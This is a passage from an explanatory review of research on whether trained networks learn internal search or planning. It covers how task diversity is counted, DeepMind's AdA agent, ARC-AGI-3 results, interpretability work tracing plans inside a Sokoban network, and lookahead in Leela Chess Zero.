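These experiments compared kinds of training text, not numbers of tasks. To find a threshold number of tasks, researchers would have to decide what counts as one task. Suppose a body of text contains conversions between 100 units of length. It contains 9,900 tasks if each ordered pair of units is a task, 100 if each unit's length in metres is a task, and one if converting units is the task. A model could store the 9,900 conversion factors, or store the 100 lengths and divide, so choosing a count assumes something about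 what the model has learned.

Researchers use "task diversity" to mean either the number of tasks within one class, such as straight lines, or the number of classes, such as lines and curves, as *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* points out. The two can affect training differently. More tasks within one class lengthened the plateau in the picture experiments of Kirsch and colleagues, but training on several classes of function at once has shortened it.

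Adding text to a language corpus usually adds new tasks, more examples of old tasks, and new facts at once. There is therefore no simple equivalent of the test that Raventós and colleagues used, which adds data while keeping the tasks fixed. Researchers could insert an artificial family of rules into ordinary text and vary the number of distinct rules in the family. This would give a threshold for that family, but not for the text as a whole.

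Training tasks are easier to count when a model is fine-tuned on collections of labelled tasks. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on tasks phrased as instructions. As they added more groups of tasks, the model did better on kinds of task they had left out of the training. The same training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, possibly because the training tasks used up their capacity. The benefit of variety and the effect of limited capacity both resemble results from small networks. But the models were following written instructions rather than inferring a rule from examples, and the improvement did not reveal a threshold.

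The evidence on transient generalization is also limited. In SmolLM3, the effect of the most similar example first weakened relative to that of the requested number, then grew stronger again. The model still learned to choose the correct form, unlike the small networks, which lost their ability to generalize. The pressure to memorize may also be weaker in language training because new text keeps introducing new tasks, whereas the small experiments used a fixed list.

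### AdA and its billions of tasks

Researchers can count the tasks in a game environment because they generate them. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) describes AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning in simulated three-dimensional worlds. A typical task is to find out which objects combine to make something useful. For example, a purple cube may replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come near each other. Some of these rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

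AdA gets several attempts at each task and keeps its memory between them, as the earlier bandit agents did. DeepMind tested it on 1,000 new tasks with combinations of goals and rules that were not in the training pool. On the first attempt, AdA earned more than 80% of a specially fine-tuned agent's reward in 40% of the tasks. By the thirteenth attempt, it did so in 72%. On 30 tasks written by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players.

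Bauer and colleagues varied several factors that also matter in small networks:

- **Model size.** Performance improved as the transformer grew from 6 million to 265 million weights, especially when the agent had more attempts. The largest version needed early guidance from a smaller trained agent, and without it did worse than a network with 23 million weights.
- **Memory.** A longer memory helped even when all the attempts at a task already fitted into a shorter one. An ordinary recurrent network failed to adapt, but adding attention over its past states recovered most of the transformer's performance.
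- **Number of tasks.** Agents trained with a pool of 25 billion tasks did better on new tasks than agents trained with 200 million. The gap was wider for a network with 75 million weights than for one with 23 million.
- **Complexity.** When every task took place in the same empty room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones. With varied landscapes, performance kept improving up to the largest size in that comparison, 75 million.

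The wider gap for the larger network suggests that it overfitted the smaller pool more, similar to the finding that extra capacity can raise the threshold in small networks. But two pool sizes aren't enough to locate a threshold, and both may be above it. The curriculum also matters because it concentrated training on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent.

The 200 million tasks in AdA's smaller pool also can't be compared directly with 16,384 random lines, because each AdA task combines a world with a game. The smaller pool combined 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, and the larger one combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. A network could overfit to the 4,000 worlds without memorizing 200 million separate tasks.

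AdA clearly learns at run time, but its behaviour doesn't show how. The researchers describe its early attempts as testing hypotheses. An agent planning over a whole series of attempts might give up some early reward to learn more, but AdA did equally well on its first attempt whether it had one attempt or eight. Keeping the early reward may have been the best policy for these tasks, or training may have favoured immediate rewards. Part of the network also learned during training to predict rewards and actions four steps ahead, so even signs of foresight would not show that planning had emerged without help from the designers.

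XLand-MiniGrid, a later and simpler version of AdA's environment on a flat grid, makes such experiments easier to repeat. It includes ready-made sets of up to millions of tasks.

Researchers have also tested language models as agents in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 attempts and found that models often understood an action's local effect but misunderstood the game as a whole. The newer *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, covers a later model and a set-up that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, so the earlier scores are out of date. The earlier failures still show how an agent can learn the effects of its actions without learning enough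 to plan.

### Planning inside a Sokoban network

Agents that play Sokoban are the closest match to the strict definition of a mesa-optimizer. In this puzzle, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Looking ahead is valuable because the player can't pull a box, so one careless push into a corner can make a level impossible.

In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without giving it a planning algorithm. The trained network solved more levels when it had extra time to compute before its first move. This is only behavioural evidence of planning. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the result in 2024 with a network of 1.29 million weights. They found that it sometimes walked in circles before difficult moves, which gave it more time to compute. They could also read its future moves from its internal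 state and change what it did by altering that state.

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained simple readouts to detect the agent's plans for where to move and where to push each box. These plans formed and changed over successive steps of computation, and altering a plan made the agent follow the altered version. During training, the plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation. The researchers concluded that the agent's method resembled a parallel search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

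Suppose a box is on square 2 of a corridor and its target is square 6, so the player has to push it from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. A search that only works forwards marks one square per round, so it needs four rounds. A search that also works backwards from the target marks squares 2 and 5 in the first round and 3 and 4 in the second, so it needs two.

Also in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's internal channels represent pushing a box in a particular direction, and strong activity at a square means the network plans to push a box that way from there. Learned connections extend these paths one square at a time. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which allows another path to replace it.

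This is much closer to search than induction heads or steps of gradient descent on past examples are. The network builds possible paths, drops those that fail and acts on those that remain. The other half of the definition, an explicitly represented objective, is less certain. The backward search begins at the targets, so the network does represent what it has to reach. But the researchers have not found a separate part that scores complete plans, and the way paths grow may direct the search instead.

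The result also shows that gradient descent can reach a working search procedure, which the 2019 argument left in doubt. It provides less evidence about task diversity. The standard training set has 900,000 levels, but these studies do not identify a number of levels above which planning replaces stored responses.

### Looking ahead in chess

Researchers must test a chess network without the program's hand-written search to find out whether the network itself has learned to look ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs. They chose difficult positions with one clearly best line of play. Disturbing the network's internal signals for the square of a future move often worsened its choice of the current move. A readout of those signals could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy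 in positions where the network had found the line.

Diogo Cruz extended the work in 2025 and found that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. In some cases, it processed more than one possible sequence of moves. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position.

These results partly resolve the 2019 dispute over whether a chess network would rely on heuristics or learn to search. The network looks ahead in at least some positions, so it does more than react to the current board. But it could represent a good continuation without comparing many alternatives, and the selected positions aren't enough to determine how much of its strength comes from looking ahead. Its fixed number of layers also limits how long it could search. The evidence for an internal optimizer is therefore weaker in chess than in Sokoban, where researchers have traced how the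 network extends and abandons its plans.
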